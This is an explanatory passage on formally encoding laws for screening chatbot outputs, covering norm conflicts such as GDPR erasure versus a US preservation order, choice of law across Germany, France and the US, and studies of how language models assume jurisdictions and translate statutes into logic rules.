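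A New York court's order to keep a chat seems to conflict with the duty to erase it when a European user has a right to erasure. Article 17(3)(b) of the GDPR does not resolve the conflict, because the order is not an obligation under EU or member state law. The higher-law principle doesn't help either, since no legislature or court stands above both systems. The principles that favor the newer or more specific norm assume a single legal system whose norms are meant to fit together, so it would be odd to settle the conflict by asking whether the order is newer than the GDPR.

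The case is a fair example of conflicting norms, but only for some of the chats. Article 17(3)(e) also exempts data that a company needs to establish, exercise or defend legal claims, and it does not specify where the lawsuit must take place. If OpenAI needed a chat for its defence, EU law would not require the company to erase it, so there would be no conflict. It seems doubtful that this exemption covers the chats of millions of people who had nothing to do with the lawsuit. A court would have to decide which chats fall outside the exemption, and for those the conflict is real.

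Each legal system has its own view of which norm prevails. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a French statute against disclosing evidence abroad did not take away an American court's power to order disclosure. Article 48 of the GDPR takes nearly the opposite position, under which a foreign court's order to transfer or disclose personal data can be recognized or enforced only if it is based on an international agreement. Article 48 does not mention orders merely to preserve data. A programmer who put both views into one superiority relation would create another cycle. Running the rules separately for each legal system and comparing the verdicts is safer, but it requires knowing which systems' law applies.

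### What a solver can return

DDL derives nothing from an unresolved conflict, but answer set programming (ASP) can return several sets of conclusions. The programmer must then choose between a credulous reading, which accepts any conclusion that appears in at least one set, and a sceptical reading, which accepts only those that appear in all of them. For the T-shirt, the credulous reading gives both the ban and the permission, and the sceptical reading gives neither.

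*Not What You Meant* (2026) shows how much an answer can depend on the chosen reading of the rules. Its test programs contain rules that depend on each other's negation. Solvers certified the correct answer to each query under Prolog's search procedure, under a semantics with a third value, "undefined", and under the credulous and sceptical readings. A single program could have up to four different answers, and language models had to follow whichever reading the prompt specified. OpenAI's o4-mini, an older reasoning model, reached 94.8%. In most of its errors, it correctly recognised a circular negation as undefined but then treated it as false. If the query were "is this output forbidden?", that mistake would lead to approving an output whose status the rules leave undefined.

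Robaldo and Pozzato prefer to flag conflicts explicitly. They point out that most logics that tolerate conflicts make a conflict look like any other consistent set of statements, so nobody notices it. Their system records each conflict so that software can report it to the legislature, which can then amend the law. They also want to record duties that circumstances make impossible to fulfil, because nobody should be sanctioned for breaking one. A provider can't wait for an amendment, but it can use the same flag to escalate an output.

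Facts can clash as well. One image classifier may find a banned symbol on a sticker while another finds a Hindu swastika. Classical logic lets a solver derive anything from such a contradiction. The American logician Nuel Belnap proposed a remedy in 1977, a logic with four values, which a program can implement by storing two separate answers for every predicate:

| Evidence for | Evidence against | Value |
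| --- | --- | --- |
| yes | no | true |
| no | yes | false |
| no | no | unknown |
| yes | yes | contradictory |

The contradiction about the predicate "symbol" then doesn't spread to the rest of the case. A compliance checker can use the four values for facts and list clashes between norms separately. Separating them is useful because a better photograph may settle whether the sticker shows a banned symbol, but more evidence won't settle which of two equally strong norms prevails.

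Evaluating rules of this kind on fixed evidence is fast. But deciding whether some way of filling in the unknown facts would produce a violation is NP-complete in general, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Forty unknown facts, for example, give about a trillion combinations to try.

A screener could act on the possible results as follows:

| Result | Action |
| --- | --- |
| A ban that no exception defeats | Block |
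| No ban, no conflict, and all relevant facts known | Pass |
| An unknown fact that could change the verdict | Look for the fact, otherwise escalate |
| A contradictory fact that could change the verdict | Escalate with the evidence for both sides |
| A ban against a permission, without a priority | Hold the output back and escalate |
| A ban against a duty to act, without a priority | Escalate before doing either |

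The last two rows differ because when a permission conflicts with a ban, only acting can break a norm. If the screener holds the T-shirt back, the worst outcome is a false block. With OpenAI's logs, both keeping and deleting may be unlawful, so there is no safe default. Conflicts over a chatbot's text will mostly be between permissions and bans, since the law seldom requires a chatbot to write something (corrections and compulsory warnings are exceptions). An agent that deletes records or sends reports will more often face conflicts with no safe default.

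### Seven reasoners on one licence agreement

*Compliance checking on first-order knowledge* (Robaldo, Batsakis and colleagues, 2024) tests how well existing software handles conflicting norms and duties that compensate for a violation. It encodes the same small licence agreement for seven reasoners. Under the agreement, a licensee must not evaluate a product without a licence or publish the results without approval. A licensee who publishes without approval must remove the results, and one commissioned to do an independent evaluation must publish them. Of the eight encoded norms, four override others and one compensates for a violation. The encoding omits all time limits, including the original 24 hours for removing the results.

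All seven reasoners could handle the agreement, but with different amounts of work. Some use explicit priorities. The others use negation as failure, so the programmer has to invent and keep track of an extra predicate for each exception. PROLEG, a reasoner built on Prolog, originally used negation as failure too, but its developers switched to explicit exceptions after feedback from lawyers and law students.

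Compensation was awkward in every language. Robaldo and colleagues had to write a special rule each time to recognise that removing the results made up for publishing them without approval. Even the public version of SPINdle, perhaps the best-known reasoner for defeasible logic, lacks the ⊗ operator for compensation. SPINdle also can't process rules with variables, so a program has to copy each rule for every licensee and every product.

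The reasoners then checked randomly generated cases on an ordinary PC:

| Reasoner | How it handles exceptions | Explains its result | Seconds for 50 cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| clingo (ASP) | negation as failure | no | 0.05 |
| DLV2 (ASP) | negation as failure | no | 0.06 |
| DLV (extended ASP) | priorities | no | 0.10 |
| SHACL | negation as failure | no | 0.15 |
| SPINdle | priorities | no | 0.19 |
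| PROLEG | priorities | yes | 1.37 |
| Arg2P | priorities | yes | 1,927 |

PROLEG took only about 0.03 seconds per case, which is fast enough for a screener that checks one output at a time and lists the rules behind a block. Robaldo and colleagues conclude that explanations greatly increase computation time. This is true of Arg2P, which needed over half an hour because it builds a graph of all the arguments for and against each conclusion.

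More rules slowed the reasoners considerably. With 200 copies of the agreement, or 1,600 norms, PROLEG and SPINdle each took more than 15 seconds to check ten cases. The copies never interact, whereas the norms in a real legal code do, so the test measures speed on a large rule set but not the difficulty of a varied one.

### Running the GDPR over linked data

Robaldo's later *Deontic Logic Reified* encodes real legislation, Chapter II of the GDPR, in 65 rules. The chapter contains the principles for processing personal data. The rules run directly on linked data, a web standard that stores facts as triples such as (Anna, has age, 14). Of these rules, 26 create duties, permissions and the like, 24 define what counts as fulfilling them, and 15 are exceptions.

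The system handles exceptions in two passes. In the first, it checks whether each rule's exceptions apply, and whenever one does, it checks that exception's own exceptions. In the second, it works backwards from the last exception to decide which conclusions survive. Suppose Anna, who is 14, has consented to an online service's use of her data. Her consent makes the processing lawful, but an exception makes consent invalid under the age of 16. Her country has lowered the age limit to 14, as the GDPR allows, and this defeats the exception. Nothing defeats the lower limit, so her consent stands.

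On randomly generated data, the system took 1.9 to 2.0 seconds on average, compared with 3.1 to 3.3 seconds for an older SHACL reasoner with the same rules. Robaldo attributes the speedup to using priorities instead of negation as failure. But the new system also runs on a leaner software library, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

The system has two important limits for a screener. Robaldo tested whether the rules produce the expected conclusions but relied on an earlier project for their legal accuracy. The system also doesn't detect conflicts. If two duties clash and nobody has entered an exception, both remain active and the user gets no alert. These 65 rules can't decide the invoice example either, because they don't cover Chapter III, which contains the right to erasure.

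### Who decides the ranking

A lawyer might object that ranking norms is itself a legal judgment, and that an encoding hides this judgment. The licence agreement supports this objection. It does not settle what happens if a licensee has a commission to publish the results of an evaluation but no approval to do so. Robaldo and colleagues gave priority to the duty to publish, and acknowledge in their article that they added this priority themselves. In the program, however, it looks the same as the priorities that follow from the agreement's text.

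Such choices are even harder to notice when a program ranks rules by specificity. As the worksheet showed, whether the program finds a priority can depend on whether the programmer repeated two conditions, and someone who writes rules all day may not think of that as a legal decision.

The objection is a good reason to document priorities but a weaker one to prefer direct judgment. A language model that reads both norms and gives a verdict also has to rank them, and may rank them differently the next time. A lawyer can at least review and challenge the entries in a formal list. This works much better if each entry records who approved it and its basis, for instance "Article 17(3)(b)", "later law" or "our own reading".

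The programmer can also leave out a doubtful priority, as long as the solver flags unresolved conflicts. In the licence agreement, the solver would then have flagged a commissioned evaluation without approval for a person to review, and the two companies could have settled the question in their contract.

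## Deciding which jurisdiction's law applies

Suppose a Hamburg resident on holiday in Florida asks a chatbot in English for a sheet of swastika stickers. She emails the sheet to a friend in Paris, who puts the stickers on lamp posts. Her location points to American law, her home points to German law, and the place where people see the stickers points to French law. The language of her request does little to narrow the choice, because dozens of countries use English.

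A screener has to establish which countries claim that their laws govern the output, where the user and the people affected by the output are, and which version of each law was in force.

### Claims, places and dates

A criminal court applies only its own country's criminal law. It decides whether that law covers the act without considering whether a foreign law would fit better, so two countries' criminal laws can both apply to the same output. In private disputes, for example over contracts or defamation, a court may have to apply another country's law, which it selects using choice-of-law rules. These rules belong to a field called private international law. Each country has its own, though EU countries share many of them.

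Applying the law of the place where someone acted can give the opposite result from applying the law of the place where the harm occurred. In 2000, a Paris court ordered Yahoo to block French users' access to auctions of Nazi memorabilia on its American website. Yahoo had posted the auctions in the United States, where they were lawful, but the court applied French law because damage occurred in France. In Dow Jones v Gutnick (2002), a defamation case, Australia's High Court similarly treated an online article as published where a reader downloads it.

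*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo et al., 2026) lists several locations that could determine which law applies to an AI system: where it operates, where its servers are, and where its developer, deployer, user or the people it affects are. Providers probably know most about the user, but the user's location may be the wrong one to use. If somebody in Ohio asks about the Munich publishing house, the reputation at stake is in Munich.

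The law that applies can depend on where a user lives or on where she is when she acts. A consumer living in Italy who buys web hosting from an American company can sue in Italy and rely on Italian consumer protection because she lives there, even if the contract names New York's courts and American law. A criminal ban may instead depend on where she was when she acted.

Which law applies can also depend on the date. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that section 86a did not reach a man who had uploaded swastikas to YouTube from the Czech Republic. Since 1 January 2021, German law has also covered such acts abroad if people in Germany can see the symbol and the offender is German or has their main livelihood there. If the teacher in Florida posts her stickers on a public website, a program that still uses the old rule will miss the offence.

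A programmer can give every rule a start date and an end date, so the solver uses only the rules in force on the relevant day. For a crime, that is normally the day of the act, though German courts apply a milder law if one takes effect before the judgment. If a user asks a chatbot "Could my landlord do that in 2019?", the relevant time is 2019. A screener therefore needs the old versions of each rule as well as the current one.

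Deleting a repealed rule may not be enough either. *Logical Models for Private International Law* (Rotolo and Sartor 2024) treats removing a norm from a legal code as also removing whatever implies it. Suppose a legislature lifts the ban on one symbol, and the programmer deletes the rule for that symbol. If another rule bans every symbol on a list that still includes it, the program will keep deriving the ban.

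### Choice of law as a program

Dung and Sartor (2011), in *The Modular Logic of Private International Law*, showed how to write choice-of-law rules as a program. They divide each country's law into modules, which are separate sets of rules that can query one another. A top-level module makes four queries in order:

1. Do this country's courts have jurisdiction?
2. Is this particular court competent?
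3. Which country's law applies?
4. What outcome follows from that law?

In their example, a British software supplier sues an Italian customer in Bologna for €20,000, the sum their contract sets for a breach. Under Italian law, the judge could reduce an excessive sum. The program finds that Italy has jurisdiction and that the Bologna court is competent, both because of where the customer is based. The contract doesn't name a law, so the program looks for the party that provides the characteristic performance, here the software, and identifies the British supplier. It then queries the British module, which has no rule for reducing the sum, and derives that the customer owes the full €20,000.

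The Italian and British rules on excessive sums never enter the same proof, so they need no priority over each other.

For wrongs such as defamation, the Italian module has three rules, simplified here:

- applies(C) ← harm_in(C) ∧ ¬request ∧ ¬common_home
- applies(C) ← act_in(C) ∧ request(C) ∧ ¬common_home
- applies(C) ← all_parties_live_in(C)

Suppose a chatbot run from California damages the reputation of a company in Milan. An Italian court would apply Italian law by default because the harm occurred in Italy, but the company may request Californian law instead. A German court has the opposite default, applying the law of the place where the wrongdoer acted unless the injured person demands the law of the place of harm. A screener checks the output before anyone has sued, when the victim's choice is still unknown, so it has to apply both laws and repeat the check for every country whose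 courts might hear the case.

The third rule also shows the main advantage of writing the selection rules down, which is that errors can be found and corrected. Italy's statute limits that exception to people who live in the same country and are its citizens, but the encoded rule checks only where they live. Dung and Sartor meant their encoding to be rough, and a lawyer can find the missing condition by comparing one line with one article of the statute. There is no such line to correct when a language model's output rests on an unstated assumption about the country.

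Some choice-of-law rules have more than one accepted reading. The convention in the software example let a court disregard the supplier's country if the contract had a closer connection with another one. English courts did this fairly readily, while courts on the Continent long did it almost never. Dung and Sartor wrote each reading as its own module and had the program return both answers. (For contracts concluded since 17 December 2009, a newer EU regulation requires a "manifestly" closer connection, so the selection rules need dates too.)

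In *Arg-tuProlog*, Calegari, Contissa and colleagues implement the modular approach in software, with separate modules for Italian law, Bulgarian law and the EU's regulation on jurisdiction. They test it on a claim against Marius, who lives in Rome. When his place of business is also in Rome, the program assigns the case to a court there. When only his place of business is changed to Sofia, the program finds grounds for jurisdiction under both Italian and Bulgarian law and reports both. A screener should do the same, since a single answer would hide one of them. However, the demonstration covers only a few articles of law and does not test an AI system's outputs.

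Rotolo and Sartor doubt that selecting one legal system always excludes the others. A court may refuse to apply a foreign rule that violates its own country's fundamental values (the public policy exception). Some domestic rules are mandatory whatever law the parties chose. A country's choice-of-law rules can also refer a case to a second country whose own rules refer it onwards. Rotolo and Sartor therefore label each rule with its legal system and rank the selected system's rules higher, unless constitutional norms of the court's own country apply. Their program can then return no conclusion, in which case a screener should escalate.

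Selecting the right law doesn't settle what its words mean. In another of their examples, a Cameroonian mother asks an Italian court to declare an Italian man the father of her daughter. Cameroon's civil code applies and sets a two-year time limit, which starts when the man stops living with the mother or stops contributing to the child's *entretien* (support) and education. The Italian judge still has to decide what counts as *entretien*, and an Italian reading may differ from a Cameroonian one.

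### Three designs for one chatbot

Suppose a provider offers the same chatbot in Germany, the United States and France. Article R645-1 of the French Penal Code penalises publicly wearing or exhibiting emblems that recall those of the organisations condemned at Nuremberg. It exempts films, shows and exhibitions that evoke history, but does not mention teaching or protest, both of which can justify displaying a swastika in Germany.

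In the first design, each country has its own module. Let A(x) be the set of countries where the chatbot is available and whose law applies to output x. The screener blocks x if forbidden(x, j) holds for at least one country j in A(x).

Alternatively, the provider can write one shared rule and give each country its own settings:

forbidden(x, j) ← bans(j) ∧ symbol(x) ∧ public(x) ∧ ¬excepted(x, j)

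The "bans" setting is false for the United States and true for Germany and France, with a different list of exceptions for each of those two. The provider can add a country by filling in a row, and if the settings are right, the verdicts are the same as with separate modules.

The simplest design to operate is a single global rule set that applies the strictest law everywhere. It blocks x if forbidden(x, j) holds for any country in J, so it doesn't need to know where anybody is. The table assumes that all four outputs are for public display and that the programmer encoded the French exceptions word for word:

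| Output | Germany | United States | France | Strictest law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| History worksheet for a class | pass | pass | block | block |
| Protest T-shirt with a boot crushing a swastika | pass | pass | block | block |
| Swastika stickers for the street | block | pass | block | block |
| Panel for a history exhibition | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The strictest-law design blocks three of the four outputs in the United States, where all four are lawful. It also blocks the worksheet and the T-shirt in Germany, whose law specifically allows them. The extra false blocks are outputs forbidden only by laws that don't apply, and adding a country to J can increase their number but not reduce it.

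A French court seems unlikely to punish a teacher over a history worksheet. If it wouldn't, the block comes from encoding the law too literally. With separate modules, that mistake would affect only outputs to which French law applies, but the strictest-law design extends it to every user worldwide. The strictest-law design also fails when one country requires what another forbids, as with OpenAI's chat logs, because neither law is stricter.

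This design makes sense for material that is illegal nearly everywhere, such as images of child sexual abuse. It blocks few lawful outputs, and nobody can get round the ban by claiming to be in another jurisdiction.

For the remaining norms, the choice between modules and settings depends on how similar the laws are. The GDPR's minimum age for consent works well as a setting because only the number differs between member states. The predicate "symbol" works badly because a single test for both Germany and France will give wrong results in one of them. German law covers the symbols of many banned organisations, including Islamic State, while the French article covers those of organisations condemned at Nuremberg and of people convicted of crimes against humanity.

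A sensible compromise is to share the factual predicates and keep the legal terms in each country's module. "The image shows a swastika" is the same fact everywhere, so the screener needs to establish it only once. Each module can then classify the swastika as a banned symbol or not. When a legislature amends the law, the programmer changes and retests only that country's module.

### Does localization enforce repressive laws?

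Section 112 of Thailand's Criminal Code punishes insulting the king with three to fifteen years in prison, and UN human rights experts have called for its repeal. If a provider used a module for Thailand, its chatbot would refuse to tell Thai users a joke about the king that it tells everybody else. Critics of localization can fairly object that the provider is helping to enforce a repressive law.

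A screener may enforce the law more thoroughly than the state could, because it checks every output, while the police can't read every private joke. Kolt and colleagues point out that legislatures write most laws expecting partial enforcement, and that perfect enforcement can be undesirable. They also hold that a well-aligned AI system would not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination.

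Defenders of localization can reply that the alternatives also harm people. The strictest-law design would apply the Thai ban to users in Berlin. Ignoring the ban could put local staff and users at risk of prosecution, or lead the government to block the chatbot. A company that follows only the laws it likes also exercises a power that no voter gave it. Kolt and colleagues warn that such selective compliance could erode the rule of law, and mention international human rights as a possible standard for hard cases.

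The public policy exception in private international law lets a court refuse to apply foreign law, but not domestic law. A German judge could use it to reject Thailand's section 112, while a judge in Bangkok would apply section 112 as domestic law. A provider could encode a similar list of laws that it refuses to apply, but if it refuses to enforce the ban in Thailand, it must accept the legal risk or leave the country.

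OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models, says that localization should never override its higher-ranking principles, "except as it relates to legal compliance". OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) describes red lines that apply in every country, including a refusal to enable persecution or mass surveillance. It also says ChatGPT will indicate in each response what type of information it has left out for legal reasons, and why. Neither document specifies whether filtering out jokes about a king would cross a red line.

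Formal rules would make the promised disclosure easier, because a screener can report the exact article of law behind a block. They would also make it easier for a government to demand that a provider install a ready-made list of bans. On balance, explicit rules seem better than a model that has silently learned to avoid the subject, since the public can at least see and contest the rules.

### What language models assume

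A provider could let a language model choose the jurisdiction. In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (June 2026), Wang and Suresh tested what happens when a question does not name a country. They wrote 60 short prompts on subjects such as unemployment insurance and protection against discrimination, and put them in English and Chinese to four models from American developers and three from Chinese developers. They ran each prompt under three conditions: no system prompt, an instruction to be helpful, and an instruction to give a single answer. This produced 2,520 responses. A bilingual annotator recorded which country's institutions each response assumed. A second person relabelled 150 of the responses and agreed with the first annotator on 83.3%.

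When the models had to give a single answer, 74.5% of the responses to English prompts assumed American institutions, and 53.3% of the responses to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese ones. Without a system prompt, the models more often compared countries or stayed general, but the pattern remained:

| Developers | Language | American institutions | Chinese institutions | Several countries or none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
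| American | English | 29.2% | 0.4% | 69.6% |
| American | Chinese | 0.8% | 42.9% | 56.3% |
| Chinese | English | 16.1% | 7.8% | 74.4% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 1.1% | 61.7% | 36.7% |

All seven models showed the same tendency under all three conditions, so language mattered more than where the developer was based. A Chinese-speaking worker in Berlin could easily receive a fluent answer about the wrong country's unemployment insurance. Wang and Suresh recommend that chatbots ask where the user is or state which country the answer covers.

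The experiment's prompts were bare phrases, and real users often give more context, so the percentages do not measure how often chatbots mislead people. The experiment also tested answers rather than screening, but a model asked only "Is this text legal?" would probably show the same tendency. The results when models were told to give a single answer are especially concerning, because a screener that must return "pass" or "block" is similarly constrained.

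Naming the place removes that ambiguity, but the model must then know the local law. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, turned posts from a legal advice forum into 100 scenarios about housing, employment, family, and crime or traffic. They put every scenario in Los Angeles, London and Sydney and asked three models from late 2024 to cite and summarise a relevant law. Two lawyers compared the 900 results with the actual provisions:

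| Place | Any hallucination | Major hallucination |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

The differences between the cities were statistically significant (p < 0.001 for both measures). Population may explain part of the gap, since more people probably write online about California's law than about New South Wales law. Curran and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but within Sydney, the models did much better on Australia's federal employment statute, with errors in 39% of citations, than on the state's tenancy statute, which they got wrong all 32 times.

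The absolute rates come from old models and are probably much too high for current ones. They also include minor errors. One answer correctly gave Californian landlords 21 days to return a deposit but cited subsection (g)(1) instead of (h)(1). The rule was in (g)(1) for years, so the citation was probably to an outdated version of the right law.

A rule module containing the current text of the law would not make that mistake, and a module for Sydney would be as reliable as one for Los Angeles if both were written with equal care. But providers have the least commercial reason to pay for modules for small jurisdictions, where language models are also likely to be weakest.

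Even when the applicable law is fixed in advance, applying it is still difficult. *Multi-Agent Legal Verifier Systems for Data Transfer Planning* (Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and Satoh, 2025) describes a checker for plans to transfer personal data between systems and countries. Three language-model agents examine the law, the business context and the risks, and a fourth combines their outputs. On 200 cases that the researchers constructed, this system reached 72% accuracy, compared with 51% for a single agent. Both used GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model.

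| Type of case (50 each) | Single agent | Four agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clearly lawful | 16% | 90% |
| Clearly unlawful | 100% | 100% |
| Lawful because of consent | 48% | 58% |
| Ambiguous | 40% | 40% |

The single agent rejected 42 of the 50 clearly lawful plans, while the four agents rejected five. Most of the improvement therefore came from fewer false blocks, but the four agents took 9.3 seconds per case instead of 1.4. Results did not improve on the ambiguous cases, where a provider would most want help.

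The experiment provides no evidence about selecting a jurisdiction. Every case concerned the same rule in Japan's data protection act, the one that limits the use of personal data to the stated purpose. No case tested the act's separate article on transfers to recipients abroad. The researchers also used the rule's old number, Article 16. It has been Article 18 since April 2022, with additional exceptions for academic research. The researchers' list of exceptions lacks these, so a checker built on it could block lawful research.

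### When the user's location is unknown or false

Formal rules can select the right law only if the facts they are given are true. An internet address gives a rough location, but a virtual private network can make a user in Munich appear to be in Dallas. A billing address is better evidence of where somebody lives than of where they are today. If the user falsely types "I'm in Texas", the solver will accept that as fact and derive that the stickers are lawful. A record of the facts behind the verdict would let an auditor find the false one later, but by then the stickers may already be on public display in Germany.

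When the location is unknown, a screener can run the modules for every country the evidence doesn't rule out. A soup recipe passes in all of them, so the chatbot doesn't need to ask where the user is. The stickers pass under American law but fail under German law, so the chatbot should ask where the user plans to display them. Wang and Suresh note that frequent questions are a burden, especially for newcomers who don't know the local terms. Asking only when the verdicts differ reduces both the number of questions and the data the provider collects about where its users are.

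## Turning statutes into formal rules

A module for Sydney is only as reliable as its rules, and writing rules by hand is slow. Horner and colleagues report that an experienced coder manages only four to five pages of law a day, with a serious risk of burnout. At that rate, one coder would need 29 to 36 working days, excluding testing, for the EU's AI Act, which fills 144 pages of the Official Journal.

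The estimate rests on anecdotes from large projects, though Horner and colleagues add that a timing experiment confirms it. In that experiment, described in *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025), participants attended a training workshop and then translated legal texts into defeasible deontic logic (DDL). They then translated short stories into facts and compared their own verdict on each story with the solver's. A mismatch meant there was a mistake somewhere.

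In one story, Mario poisons his abusive brother Alberto with arsenic. The legal text sets at least 21 years in prison for homicide, and life if the killer used poison or planned the act. The solver returned life imprisonment, as expected. But under one rule written for the story, buying arsenic and poisoning Alberto with it counts as premeditation, which a court would have to decide. A test like this shows that the rules match the coder's reading of the law, which may still be wrong.

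### How far coders agree

Horner and colleagues also report an experiment in which three experienced coders encoded the same provisions of Australia's Copyright Act in DDL. They first worked independently, then agreed on a common set of terms and wrote the rules again, still independently.

| What the coders had in common | Without agreed terms | With agreed terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical terms | 0–10% | 30–56% |
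| Terms with the same meaning | about 50% | 85% |
| Identical rules | 0% | 10–30% |
| Rules with the same meaning | 3% | 26–53% |

A shared vocabulary helped a lot, but the coders still wrote rules with different meanings about half the time or more.

Section 40 of the Act, which allows fair dealing with a work "for the purpose of research or study", shows how such differences arise. One coder encoded "research or study" as a single predicate and another as two. According to Research Features' *Digital distortions arising when encoding regulation*, only the version with two predicates follows the case law, because an Australian court had considered research and study separately in De Garis v Neville Jeffress Pidler. The two versions give the same result if whoever answers the single predicate tests both words properly, but that person might instead apply one vague test of "something scholarly".

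Huggins, Witt and Burdon, in *Digital distortions and interpretive choices*, use the term "digital distortions" for such gaps between a regulation and its code. They compare coding a regulation to drawing a map, since both have to leave things out and serve some purposes better than others. They encoded the ePayments Code, a voluntary Australian code for electronic payments, to inform consumers. Their encoding would need changes for another purpose, such as checking what a bank's AI agent does.

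Horner and colleagues point out that only courts can interpret a provision authoritatively, and they do so only for the parts that have been disputed in court. For most provisions, an encoding can therefore follow a defensible reading, but there is no official answer to compare it with. A provider should document its readings in the same way as its priorities between norms.

The agreement figures may overstate the problem for screening, since two rule sets can be written differently and still give the same verdict in almost every case. Lawyers who never write code also disagree about statutes. The rate at which verdicts differ is more useful to a screener.

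### From a clause to rules

Autoformalization, the use of a language model to translate ordinary text into formal rules or statements, could reduce the cost of encoding. The term comes from mathematics, as Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, in *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization*, note, where it refers to translating mathematics into a form that a proof assistant can check. For a statute, the procedure usually looks like this:

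1. Split the text into short passages.
2. Name the predicates that each passage needs.
3. Write the rules with these predicates.
4. Check the rules, for instance with a solver and test cases.
5. Repair the faulty rules and check again.

(Amazon sells a tool that drafts rules from a company's policy documents in a similar way.)

Horner and colleagues tried this on the complaint-handling part of the Australian Telecommunications Consumer Protections Code. DeepSeek-R1 split the text, and several models wrote DDL rules for 22 passages, with step-by-step instructions and three worked examples in the prompt. The passages include clause 8.2.1(a)(xiv), the earlier example about closing complaints. It allows this only with the customer's consent or after compliance with clause 8.2.1(c), (d) or (e). A correct encoding looks like this, with shortened names:

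- c1: complaint ⇒ O(¬close)
- c2: complaint, consent ⇒ P(close)
- c3: complaint, complied_c ⇒ P(close)
- c4: complaint, complied_d ⇒ P(close)
- c5: complaint, complied_e ⇒ P(close)

It also needs four priorities to rank each permission above the ban. Horner and colleagues left priorities out of their study because they were rarely needed to represent the text. Without priorities, consent produces the same deadlock as in the souvenir T-shirt case, but a screener that blocks only when a ban is proven would still give the right verdict here.

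One faulty encoding in the study includes rules c2 to c5 but omits c1. The included rules are correct, but without c1 nothing forbids closing a complaint, so an AI agent could close every complaint on arrival and still pass the check.

Another faulty encoding includes the ban but gives it four conditions: no consent, and no compliance with (c), (d) or (e). This reads like the English sentence, and Horner and colleagues object only that the conditions are unnecessary. In a screener they could do harm, because the ban never applies unless someone records that the customer did *not* consent.

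### Scoring the rules

Horner and colleagues graded each passage with six questions. The first is whether the rules cover everything in the passage. The others concern each rule separately, in this order:

- Is its syntax valid?
- Is its meaning right?
- Does it correctly use obligation, permission and prohibition?
- Are its conditions appropriate?
- Do its predicates have clear names, and does it reuse existing ones?

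A rule that fails one of these questions automatically fails the ones after it. A rule's score is the share of the five questions it passes. The passage's score is the average of its rules' scores, halved if anything is missing.

The encoding without the ban therefore scores 0.5, provided the four permissions are flawless. Now suppose an encoding has all five rules, but c2 contains O(close) instead of P(close), so the provider *must* close a complaint when the customer consents. Rule c2 passes two of its five questions and scores 0.4, so the passage scores (4 + 0.4) / 5 = 0.88, which is high for an encoding that turns a permission into a duty. Horner and colleagues also report a stricter score that counts only flawless passages, and both encodings get zero on it.

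They then compared the models' rules with an encoding that experts had written by hand. A rule counted as a full match if its conditions and its conclusion both had the same meaning as in the experts' version:

| Model and set-up | Rules written | Full matches | Share of the model's rules | Share of the experts' 52 rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3, one passage at a time | 57 | 36 | 63% | 69% |
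| GPT-4o, all passages at once | 36 | 29 | 81% | 56% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on 44 other passages | 45 | 36 | 80% | 69% |

In this comparison, the models never confused obligations, permissions and prohibitions, but conditions were harder to get right. For 44 of the experts' rules, o3 wrote a rule with the right conclusion, but it got the conditions wrong in eight of these cases.

Some of the apparent errors were improvements on the experts' encoding. Clause 8.2.1(b) requires a provider to explain to customers who are unhappy with the timeframes, or who want urgent treatment, how it prioritises complaints. The experts encoded only the duty to the unhappy customers, so models that encoded both duties lost marks. Horner and colleagues also counted 52 rules in the experts' encoding, where an earlier team had reported 36, so even the number of rules in a finished encoding is open to dispute.

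These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would very probably do better. A later revision of the study uses newer models, a more precise measure of completeness and a separate repair step. Reasoning models had already brought progress by the end of 2024. Stanford Law School's *Breakthroughs in LLM Reasoning Show a Path Forward for Neuro-symbolic Legal AI* (2024) had GPT-4o and o1-preview encode an insurance policy that set one deadline for a medical visit and another for confirming it. GPT-4o left out the confirmation deadline, while o1-preview encoded both.

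Even o1-preview's version contains a choice that a lawyer should see. It turned "six months" into 183 days. If the policy means calendar months, the period is 181 days from 1 January in most years and 184 days from 1 March.

### The vocabulary problem

Formal rules need consistent predicate names, but the models in the telecommunications study rarely produced them. For the condition that a provider can resolve a complaint within 15 days, the experts used one predicate throughout, while the models used "resolveIn15Days" in one passage and "resolvedBy15Days" in another. A solver treats these as unrelated predicates, so a fact recorded under one name doesn't satisfy a rule condition that uses the other.

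Cross-references failed for the same reason. The models gave the complaint-closing rule a predicate for "complied with clause 8.2.1(c)", but their encoding of clause 8.2.1(c) included no rule that established that predicate. Unless someone enters the predicate by hand, a provider that has complied with the clause still can't close the complaint under the encoded rules.

Simple remedies didn't help much. When Horner and colleagues gave the models a list of all earlier predicates, the models reused more of them, but often in the wrong places. When one model named the predicates and another wrote the rules, changing the second model made little difference, which suggests that most errors came from the naming.

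Saha, Woodlief and colleagues (2026) encountered a related problem with Virginia's driving code in *NEUROSTAR*. Their system translates each section into temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. Two language models each write two candidate formulas, one at each of two randomness settings. A program then looks for sequences of events that one candidate allows and another forbids. A language model checks these sequences against the legal text, and the models that wrote the candidates revise their formulas until they agree.

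The models needed this help because their four initial candidates had the same meaning for only 25% of the 108 sections, which averaged 273 words. The figure was 87% for a set of robot instructions that averaged nine words.

After revision, the candidates converged for 107 sections. One of the resulting formulas was trivially true. For each of the other 106, human reviewers looked at one of the shortest sequences of events that the formula forbids and decided whether the law also forbids it. It did in 89 cases (84%). In the other 17, the candidates had converged on a formula that forbids something the law does not.

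Saha and colleagues identify missing predicates as the main limitation. The 352 predicates that a language model had compiled for the whole driving code were not enough. For example, Virginia's section on aggressive driving lists several kinds of conduct, such as speeding and following too closely, but the generated formula requires only that the car never be in the state "aggressive driving". This is correct but nearly useless, because somebody still has to decide which driving is aggressive. The formulas also often omitted distances, speeds and the names of particular roads because there were no predicates for them.

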